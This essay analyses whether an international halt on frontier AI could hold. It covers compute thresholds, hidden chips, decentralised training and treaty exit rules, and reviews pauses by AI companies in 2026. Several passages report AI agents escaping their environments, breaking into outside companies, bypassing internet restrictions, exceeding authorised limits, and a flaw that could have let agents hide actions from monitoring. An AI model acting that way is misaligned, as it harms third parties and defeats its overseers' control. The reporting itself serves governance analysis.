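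A halt would change the comparison, because the frontier would stop moving and scattered training could only get closer to it. The computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a run with 0.1% of frontier computing is a little over four years behind. If a frontier run took 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of it would be 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already where MIRI's ban begins.

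This is why the agreement restricts research into decentralised training. If that fails, Barnett suggests further measures, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks. The restriction also comes partly too late, since companies and smaller groups have already published some of their methods and continue to do so. Present evidence suggests that decentralised training is a problem for a halt of ten years or more, but much less of one for a halt of two or three.

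### When existing models can do the research

MIRI's plan lets people keep using existing models, on the premise that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That premise is considerably weaker now. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Claude agents did better than human researchers at correcting deception in other models. Scher wrote in June that humans were still important in AI research, but that AI systems would probably do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement took effect.

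Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can "substantially aid" the development of models that could do catastrophic harm directly. He also says that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, so people could keep using them during a halt. Holding both positions is getting harder. No study shows that a model can keep improving AI for years without human researchers, so his claim about existing systems may still be true in that strict sense. But an agreement signed today could hardly leave the use of the best models unmonitored based on the limits of their 2025 predecessors.

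If models can do AI research, the amount of research done under a ban is no longer limited by the number of people willing to break the law. A ban that cut human effort to 10% of its former level might achieve little if the remaining researchers could run thousands of AI assistants. If the assistants brought progress back to half its former rate, a hundredfold fall in the computing needed would take about 8 years instead of 42.

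The assistants would also be hard to find. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that the finished model can run on only a few. MIRI chose the limit of 16 H100-equivalents with training in mind, and that limit would be far too generous for running a model that could do dangerous research. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many sites, each too small for inspectors to notice, could together run as much AI as one large datacentre.

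Governments also cannot reliably get rid of a dangerous model once it exists. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government.

For now, most of the models that are best at research are in company datacentres. Inspectors there could use software to screen users' requests, as many companies already do for biological weapons, or allow the chips to run only approved models. Scher thinks users might disguise their requests, and officials would struggle to establish that an approved model couldn't do AI research. But such monitoring would be much better than nothing, and he points out that people have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring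 machines than to monitoring human researchers.

A partial halt may not remain an option for long. If Astral Codex Ten is right that open models will match Fable and Mythos by the middle of 2027, anyone with a small cluster will be able to run such a model, and no later agreement could recall them. People who want a halt therefore have reason to oppose the release of these models even while development continues.

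AI researchers still need to run experiments, and experiments need chips. If a shortage of chips is the main limit on AI research, thousands more assistants would not speed it up much, and hardware controls would still work. If good ideas are the main limit, the assistants could make up for a shortage of chips. Scher says nobody has publicly established which is true.

### How near to total, and for how long

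The number of hidden chips needed to train a dangerous model gives a rough estimate of how complete a halt has to be. Suppose that training such a model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a figure invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as MIRI assumes, a secret project with 100,000 of them could finish the run in just under four months. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model in that time as algorithms improve.

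| Years into the halt | No research ban (3× a year) | Progress at half that rate | Progress at a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 6,400 | 58,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 410 | 33,000 |
| 30 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 3,700 |

Scher and colleagues were unsure whether inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and thought clusters below 100 might be quite difficult to find. Without a research ban, the number of chips needed to defeat a halt falls below 1,000 after about four years and below 100 after about six. If a ban slowed research progress to a tenth of its normal rate, that number would still be in the thousands after 30 years, and the halt could hold even if inspectors missed a fair number of chips, as long as nobody could combine them.

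These dates depend on the invented figure for the compute a dangerous model would take. If it would take only 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 chips would be enough at the start of the halt, and without a research ban, each danger point would come about two years sooner.

A halt could therefore hold for a few years while being well short of total. It would have to include the countries that make chips or have large numbers of them, and inspectors would have to find almost every large datacentre, but it could hold despite small hidden clusters and a good deal of illegal research. MIRI concedes that a five-year pause might help, and on these numbers that is near the limit of what chip controls alone could achieve. If the higher estimates of algorithmic progress are right, chip controls alone could not sustain a pause that long.

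A halt of several decades is much more demanding. Governments would have to hold algorithmic progress to roughly a seventh of its present rate or less, prevent scattered training from becoming practical, and keep models that can do AI research out of private hands. A single invention as important as the transformer could undo many years of this work. The halt would have to stop nearly all productive researchers, including any AIs, in every country with enough chips to use their results, though it would not have to stop every researcher.

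Some gaps in a halt are easier to repair than others. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett classes a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because its leaders can change their minds. He thinks the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and that algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. By this reasoning, the United States and China could reasonably start a halt before most other countries had agreed to it, but leaving research and the release of models to a later treaty would be much riskier. Barnett also warns that nobody would know exactly when it had become too late.

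## Whether governments and companies would agree to stop

A halt could last several years without most countries taking part, but it would need both the United States and China. By the start of December 2026, neither government had ordered one. During that year, AI agents broke into outside companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in response, which is some evidence about what might persuade the two governments.

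### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", with safeguards for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety falls behind.

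In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that requirement. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule required the company to stop training once a model passed a certain threshold, unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy allows a wider range of responses. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

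The old trigger would also have been hard to apply. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the change, explains that the company had left the higher safety levels largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

But Anthropic's main argument in its new policy is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and a later copy repeats that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide steps unilaterally.

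The promise had always been weaker than many people assumed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that going back on even a soft promise has bad consequences for a company, however good its reasons. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

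The episode is good evidence that a halt can't rest on companies' individual promises, but much weaker evidence that companies would resist a halt that bound all of them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

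Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or race, with invented payoffs. Each gets 10 if both stop and 2 if both race. If only one stops, it gets 0 and its rival gets 15. Each does better by racing, whether its rival stops (15 rather than 10) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race and get 2, though both would prefer 10. Only an outside penalty for racing would change this.

Suppose each company believes that winning the race would probably end in disaster, so the lone racer's payoff falls from 15 to 4. If *q* is the chance that its rival stops, a company expects 10*q* from stopping and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so stopping is better when *q* is above 25%. These companies need reassurance that the other will stop more than they need penalties, and verification could provide that reassurance. MIRI expects governments to see the payoffs this way once they understand the danger.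 Anthropic's reasoning is compatible with either these payoffs or the original ones.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its escaped agents had broken into another company, Modal Labs, as well as Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. For two weeks OpenAI stopped only the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI adds that it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

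Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a post from 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By 25 September, the company had announced that it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October.

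The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* describes what OpenAI did before it restarted training. The company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

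Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The table also includes Anthropic's November decision to postpone training its next model. Some entries in the last column are inferences from how the companies described each pause.

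| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Use of released models |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Less risky training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | About a week | Work on less capable models |
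| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Training of frontier models, from 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Use of existing models |

Six weeks is about 2% of the five-year pause that MIRI concedes might help. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when its repairs were good enough, and no outsider could have stopped OpenAI from restarting training on 1 October.

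The summer and September pauses were mainly responses to containment failures. Engineers can test whether an agent can escape its environment, patch the hole and test again. They have no comparable test for whether a future superintelligence would have the right goals. A company that pauses over an escape therefore has a natural point to resume, even if it has learned little about alignment.

Wei Dai argues that leaders hold back AI until the problems they understand seem to be solved. His critics replied that companies deploy their models regardless. In 2026, companies did hold back over a problem that everyone could understand, and they resumed once they believed they had fixed it, much as Dai would predict. But the delays were short, so solving such a problem sooner would have brought the next model only weeks earlier.

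### What the calls for a slower pace ask for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, an AI blogger, later counted 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

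The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarises these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, or even to slow down yet. They noted that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

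A company gives up very little by endorsing an option that somebody else would have to build and use. The letter is still useful to people who want a halt, because they need much the same tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and was encouraged that it could attract so much support inside the companies.

The Next Web points out that several of the same companies had publicly backed openness in AI only days earlier. If they release the weights of very capable models, they weaken the option they asked for in July, because no government can recall the copies. Anthropic did not sign the statement on openness, but Willison quotes the company as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models."

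After the breach, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself against new capabilities. Amodei went further in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to only the first of these proposals.

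Altman agreed with Amodei that pacing was needed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither promised to train models more slowly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

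Evaluators inside a company do not slow development unless someone acts on their findings. They could still make a later agreement easier to verify, and they would let outsiders see problems that companies now report themselves. All of this is well short of a halt, which Amodei rejects.

In August, Senator Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "pause AI development" and threatened action in the Senate if they refused, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. His demand left out Google, xAI and every foreign developer.

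### Washington's position

Donald Trump's position on AI safety has changed, though not towards a halt. The Washington Free Beacon reported that during the summer he went from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of frontier models because of their effect on cybersecurity. In July, Axios' *First look* said his administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety.

In late September, during the days covered by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord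 to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not limit how capable a model the companies may train. An auditor could tell the public that a company had ignored its own rules, which might embarrass it into stopping. But the company could restart whenever it chose, as OpenAI did in October.

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that need careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, which would include an international halt. He has two years left in office, and the United States would sign an agreement to halt in that time only if he changed his mind.

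Congress could try to act without him. Besides the bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the training of advanced systems, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed to ban building more AI computing power in the United States, and to ban related exports. Their bill resembles Davidson's proposal for a joint ban on new datacentres, but would apply only to the United States. It would not stop companies from training new models on the chips they already have.

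The Washington Free Beacon objects that this would let other countries overtake American companies while governments everywhere face constant cyberattacks. It adds that American military protection did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep allies from building nuclear weapons, and that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools hoping that someone else would punish an attacker.

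That criticism is fair for a pause by one country. It applies less to the agreement MIRI wants, because countries could keep their existing models, including those that find and repair security flaws, and their rivals would also have to stop. The point about protection is harder to answer. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons often got something in return, but MIRI's draft mainly offers its members safety from a danger that many of them do not yet believe in.

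### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue about AI within their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced further talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

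The United States and China agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" in talks that the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all artificial intelligence, and the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers throughout to "AI". The talks' name therefore does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about systems smarter than humans, let alone about banning them.

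On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

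Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

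TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that understanding. They would also have to decide which operations count as major. Still, each side can accept the principle without giving up anything it is building. A halt would require both governments to declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and give up stronger models. None of the terms they have announced involves any of these steps.

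The summit between Trump and Xi produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

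Export controls could both help and hinder a halt. They leave fewer advanced chips in China for inspectors to find later. But Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If that industry succeeds, it will remove one of the bottlenecks that would make a halt enforceable. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it back may also suspect a halt has the same purpose.

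### What the public wants

Most Americans appear to favour caution. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its survey warrants some care. The survey also took place before the incidents of 2026, so it can't show how much they changed people's minds.

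The condition about proof also makes the answer hard to interpret, because the 64% could include both people who expect the proof within two years and people who expect it never to come. Voters might also feel differently about a particular treaty once they heard what it would cost, who would inspect American datacentres and how long it might last. Petitions are even weaker evidence of what the average voter thinks, because people choose whether to sign them.

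Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* links those losses to farm states and trade, not AI. The losses are therefore poor evidence that voters will punish politicians who refuse to slow AI down.

### Whether a worse incident would be enough

Supporters of a halt can point to how quickly attitudes changed in 2026. In February Anthropic was explaining why it could not promise to pause. By the end of July more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, and two months later the US and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other about incidents. The July attack may not have caused all of this, since the letter's organisers had probably begun their work before OpenAI's disclosure. But the attack did little lasting harm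 and still led OpenAI to stop some of its training, so an incident that killed people might have a far greater effect.

The same events also support the more pessimistic view that even serious incidents lead only to partial, voluntary and reversible pauses. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies without permission, and OpenAI released a stronger model within two months. After each incident, companies also had a problem to fix, and they could cite the fix as a reason to continue. If this pattern holds, companies might respond to a worse incident by pausing for longer and tightening security, then resume training.

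To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of a much worse incident while there is still time for a halt to work, a 20% chance that the incident would lead both governments to adopt one, and a 50% chance that the halt would then hold. The chance of a lasting halt by this route is then 5%. If the second number is 60% instead, the chance is 15%. The events of 2026 are mainly evidence about that second number, and they suggest it is fairly low as long as governments treat each incident as a security failure at one company.

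The timing of a shock matters as much as its severity. In the AI Futures Project's games, presidents often agreed to shut everything down after a shock, but usually too late. In 2026 the governments had no inspection system ready, so even if the July attack had convinced both presidents that AI development must stop, each would have needed months or longer to find out whether the other had complied. This is a strong argument for building the tools the July letter asked for, whatever one thinks of a halt.

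The optimists' case would be stronger if Congress passed a law under which someone other than the company decides when a pause ends, or if Washington and Beijing exchanged lists of their large datacentres or let each other's inspectors into one. It would also be stronger if a company stayed stopped after a rival had overtaken it, which none of the pauses in 2026 required. The pessimists' case would be stronger if an attack did serious and lasting damage and the developer was training its next model a few weeks later, or if one government used the incident channel to report a dangerous escape and both governments carried on as before.

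## What is left if a halt fails or ends early

Governments may never agree to a halt. If they do agree, one may withdraw, or all of them may lift the halt before it is safe. They may also keep it in place long after the danger has passed. A rule that guards against one of these failures often makes another more likely.

### How an agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the exit rules of earlier agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. Governments did not define a success that would end the whole agreement in any of these cases. They mostly wrote rules for a country that wants to leave while the agreement is still in force.

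Several countries have used those rules. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and rogue states. Japan gave the notice that ended the Washington Naval Treaty. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind, and left in 2003, though many governments still don't accept that it has. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but membership doesn't prove compliance, since Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it.

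Finke imagines the NATO countries and China signing an agreement to cap training compute, much like MIRI's, while a few less capable countries stay outside it. The signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke proposes ending the halt in steps, through "relaxation conditions", rather than with one final test. The cap rises each time the signatories meet a condition, and a high enough cap would no longer restrict training.

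A good condition for ending a halt would track the real danger, even when companies with billions at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. It would also be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom, and have worked in earlier treaties. No candidate meets all four criteria. A fixed time limit is simple and familiar, but it may expire before the danger has passed. A year without AI accidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about stronger models that nobody has built, and anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the danger best, but experts would disagree about how much is enough.

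One of Finke's examples shows how a reasonable test could end a halt too soon. A research team paid people to look for a single way past a model's safeguards that worked on each of ten harmful requests. Nobody had found one after 3,000 hours of testing. The team then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a procedure for choosing the conditions later:

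1. The cap takes effect, and the members set up an organisation to work out when they can safely raise it.
2. Over the next five years, the organisation proposes conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society.
3. If the members accept the conditions, the agreement moves to its next phase, and the cap can rise as they are met.
4. If the members cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years. Otherwise it ends.
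5. At any time, a member can cite extraordinary events and leave with four months' notice.

The model for this is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI advances too quickly to wait for the research.

The most important difference from MIRI's draft is what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can keep the halt in place by refusing to amend the agreement. MIRI adds a review conference every three years, but it cannot overrule either country. Under Finke's procedure, a government that wanted to race could apparently reject every condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke's halt is more likely than MIRI's to end too early, but less likely to continue after it is no longer needed.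 Five years is also far short of the 30 or more that Yudkowsky thought alignment might need.

The two notice periods address different risks. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier datacentre took about that long. If an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up and began building, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a member that already has chips does not need to build a datacentre. On the figures used earlier, a country with 100,000 H100s could have the forbidden model within eight months of giving notice. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large clusters, which is much safer for everyone else but gives a doubtful government less reason to sign. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

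### What piles up during a pause

AI companies that are confident an agreement will expire can spend the intervening years preparing, which is one way to create an overhang. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who helped to promote responsible scaling policies, raised this worry in 2023. (He is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in the company.) He would have liked a worldwide pause that included work on chips and algorithms, but he feared that campaigners would get only a temporary ban on large training runs. Such a ban could end because companies found a way around it, because leaders accepted inadequate safeguards, or because people decided that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. The "unpause" might then bring much faster progress than if nobody had paused, and a fiercer international race.

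The size of the jump would depend on what the pause leaves unrestricted. Barnett and colleagues cited a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. The table assumes that chips keep accumulating at that rate and that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, or that a limit on research slows this progress to a tenth of its usual rate. It shows by what factor developers' effective computing power would have grown when the pause ended.

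| What the pause restricts, besides training | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 times | 77,000 times |
| Chip production | 9 times | 240 times |
| Research | 12 times | 550 times |
| Both | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

The first row is roughly the growth that would have happened without a pause, so on these assumptions an overhang returns developers to the old trend but not past it. They lose the intermediate models, each a little stronger than the last, from which researchers could have learned. The row probably overstates the jump, because companies that could not train larger models would buy fewer chips and could not test their ideas at full scale.

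MIRI's draft requires governments to restrict research but makes a cap on chip production optional, so it belongs in the third or fourth row depending on what the Executive Council decides. Even with both restrictions, companies could keep accumulating data by collecting text, recording how people use existing models, and using those models to generate more text.

Barnett and colleagues also described a simpler plan, a moratorium on making AI chips. Rivals could easily check compliance because there are only dozens of advanced chip factories. In 2025 the team thought the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. That estimate looks optimistic given the second row, unless a shortage of chips slows research a lot.

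Nobody has much direct evidence of what happens when a pause ends, because the pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, but this is weak evidence of what would follow a worldwide halt, because there would be no leader to copy.

Forethought's warning that Plan A's extra chips could shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to a day is also an extrapolation. A commenter on Forethought's post doubted that anyone could compress a year into a day, since it would mean getting around almost every bottleneck at once with no time to test the workarounds. Forethought points out that the extra chips hardly matter to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway. They are a serious concern for someone who puts the risk at 10% because they expect a shortage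 of computing power to keep progress gradual. Chips that accumulated during a pause could end that shortage and cause the explosion the pause was meant to prevent.

Even Karnofsky thought a partial pause, with no treaty or limit on chips, would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, because that would show other countries that America took the danger seriously. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

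### What people would do during a pause

In August 2026 a supporter of a pause discussed the idea with antra, a pseudonymous contributor to a group called Anima Labs, and published the conversation as *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*. Antra agreed that AI was advancing too fast but thought a pause would make things worse.

Antra mainly argues that hidden AI is unusually rewarding. A secret nuclear weapon has little everyday use and deters nobody until others know about it, whereas a secret AI could be useful from its first day. Antra also thinks the dominance of the leading companies holds back other approaches, since investors see no point in funding a small rival they expect to lose. If a halt stopped the leaders, money and talent might go into methods that need far less computing power, perhaps on the black market. Antra doubts that governments could regulate training for more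 than three or four years before somebody defected.

One reader replied that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt datacentre, and antra answered that research on new designs needs only megawatts. The reader also asked why efficiency would become more profitable if scaling stopped, since companies already pursue both. That is a good objection for existing companies, but antra was talking about people who currently stay out of the field. Barnett's study of past innovations supports antra's point that early research would be easy to hide, but it doesn't show that a hidden group could turn the results into a frontier model.

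Antra also doubts that politicians would pass the right law after an incident. Even with an optimistic 50% chance of a good law, there would be a 50% chance of a bad one that permanently damaged alignment. Whether that is a reason to avoid regulation depends on how things would go without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 60% chance of a good outcome with no law, 80% with a good law and 20% with a bad one. The gamble on a law then averages 50%, which is worse than no law. For a pessimist who puts those chances at 10%, 40% and 5%, it averages 22.5%, which is better than no law. Antra accepts that the gamble makes sense for someone pessimistic enough. Antra also disagrees with most supporters of a pause about values, seeing some good in futures where people have lost power to AIs, provided that a variety of sentient life survives.

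Antra claimed that any one of these weaknesses would make a pause infeasible. A reader objected that the conditions for success tend to occur together, because governments serious enough to stop their own companies would probably also be better at catching cheats and more careful about the law. This seems right, though it only helps once governments are serious.

By the end, the supporter was less in favour of a sudden pause but wanted to keep the option. The supporter now proposed drafting careful legislation before the next major incident, so that politicians would not have to write it in a panic.

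Another commenter expected people to lose control of superintelligence eventually, with or without a halt, but still supported one. Even if everyone then died, a halt that lasted ten years would have given eight billion people another ten years each, or 80 billion years of life in total. The calculation assumes that the delay doesn't make the eventual outcome worse, and it leaves out anyone whom better AI would have saved in the meantime.

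### Safety research under a ceiling

A halt that fails after ten years might still have been worthwhile if researchers used the time well. But somebody would have to give them good models to study without also helping those who want to build better ones. In one online exchange, a sceptic who expected a pause to be chaotic and fragile asked how that could be done, and how anyone would make money from safer systems during a pause. A company that took part in one for several years might have to lay off three quarters of its staff and earn its income by running existing models for customers.

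The other participant answered that researchers who need the newest model are probably not doing the research that a pause is meant to allow. A method that works only on the next generation of models will fail on some later generation, so the extra time should go to methods that would work on models of any strength.

The sceptic doubted that anyone could find such methods without frontier models, and thought it might be like trying to make a modern jet engine more reliable by studying only wartime propeller planes. The sceptic also supposed that a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation. If so, it has only about a 32% chance of still working after four generations (0.75⁴), and researchers would have to test it on every one. The other participant would accept repeated testing only if there were some reason to think that the chance of failure would fall towards zero.

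Readers of *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* raised the same question. One suggested testing each method on progressively stronger models, up to the limit that a treaty allowed. If methods carry over from one model to the next, a pause gives researchers time to find good ones, but if they don't, superintelligence is probably fatal with or without a pause. The same reader asked whether two to five years of experiments on GPT-4o could have produced a method that prevented the Hugging Face attack. Nobody knows, but researchers could investigate a similar question now by developing methods on old models and trying them on new ones. The results would be useful even if no halt happened.

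None of this shows officials how to separate the two kinds of research. They could control access to models, as companies do now, and limit each project's computing power, but neither measure would prevent capability spillover.

### Steps that keep their value without a halt

Barnett proposes that governments make sure they could halt AI development later, without deciding now whether to do so. He lists measures that "do not constitute a halt" and would cost fairly little today.

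Governments would find out where existing AI chips are, and require new chips to work only if they report their location. They would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large datacentres instead. They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and pay for research on monitoring how chips are used. They would require AI companies to report incidents, their hardware and what their models can do, and would protect employees who reported dangers. Barnett also suggests permanent inspectors inside the companies, like those at American nuclear plants.

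Only some of these measures are ready. In a preliminary assessment from July 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting datacentres, requiring reports on capabilities or protecting whistleblowers. They gave their lowest grade, for technology without a working prototype, to mechanisms built into the chips. Engineers may have made progress since then.

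Whistleblower protection and incident reporting are probably the most useful measures without a halt. In 2026 the public learned of several breaches because the companies chose to disclose them, and a government that relies on voluntary disclosure cannot know what it has missed. A chip register would help enforce export controls and catch smugglers. Technology for monitoring how chips are used is less useful by itself, but Plan A would need it as much as a full halt would. Barnett concedes that thorough monitoring would add little for governments that prefer to rely on lawsuits or on companies' own safety reports.

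Alignment and interpretability research would be useful with or without a halt, and governments could write it into the terms for ending one. One condition Finke considers is that researchers can fully explain a capable AI's outputs in terms of features that people understand. Nobody is close to that, but if governments adopted such a condition, ending the halt would depend on interpretability research, and people who want to restrict that research would have to explain how the halt could end without it.

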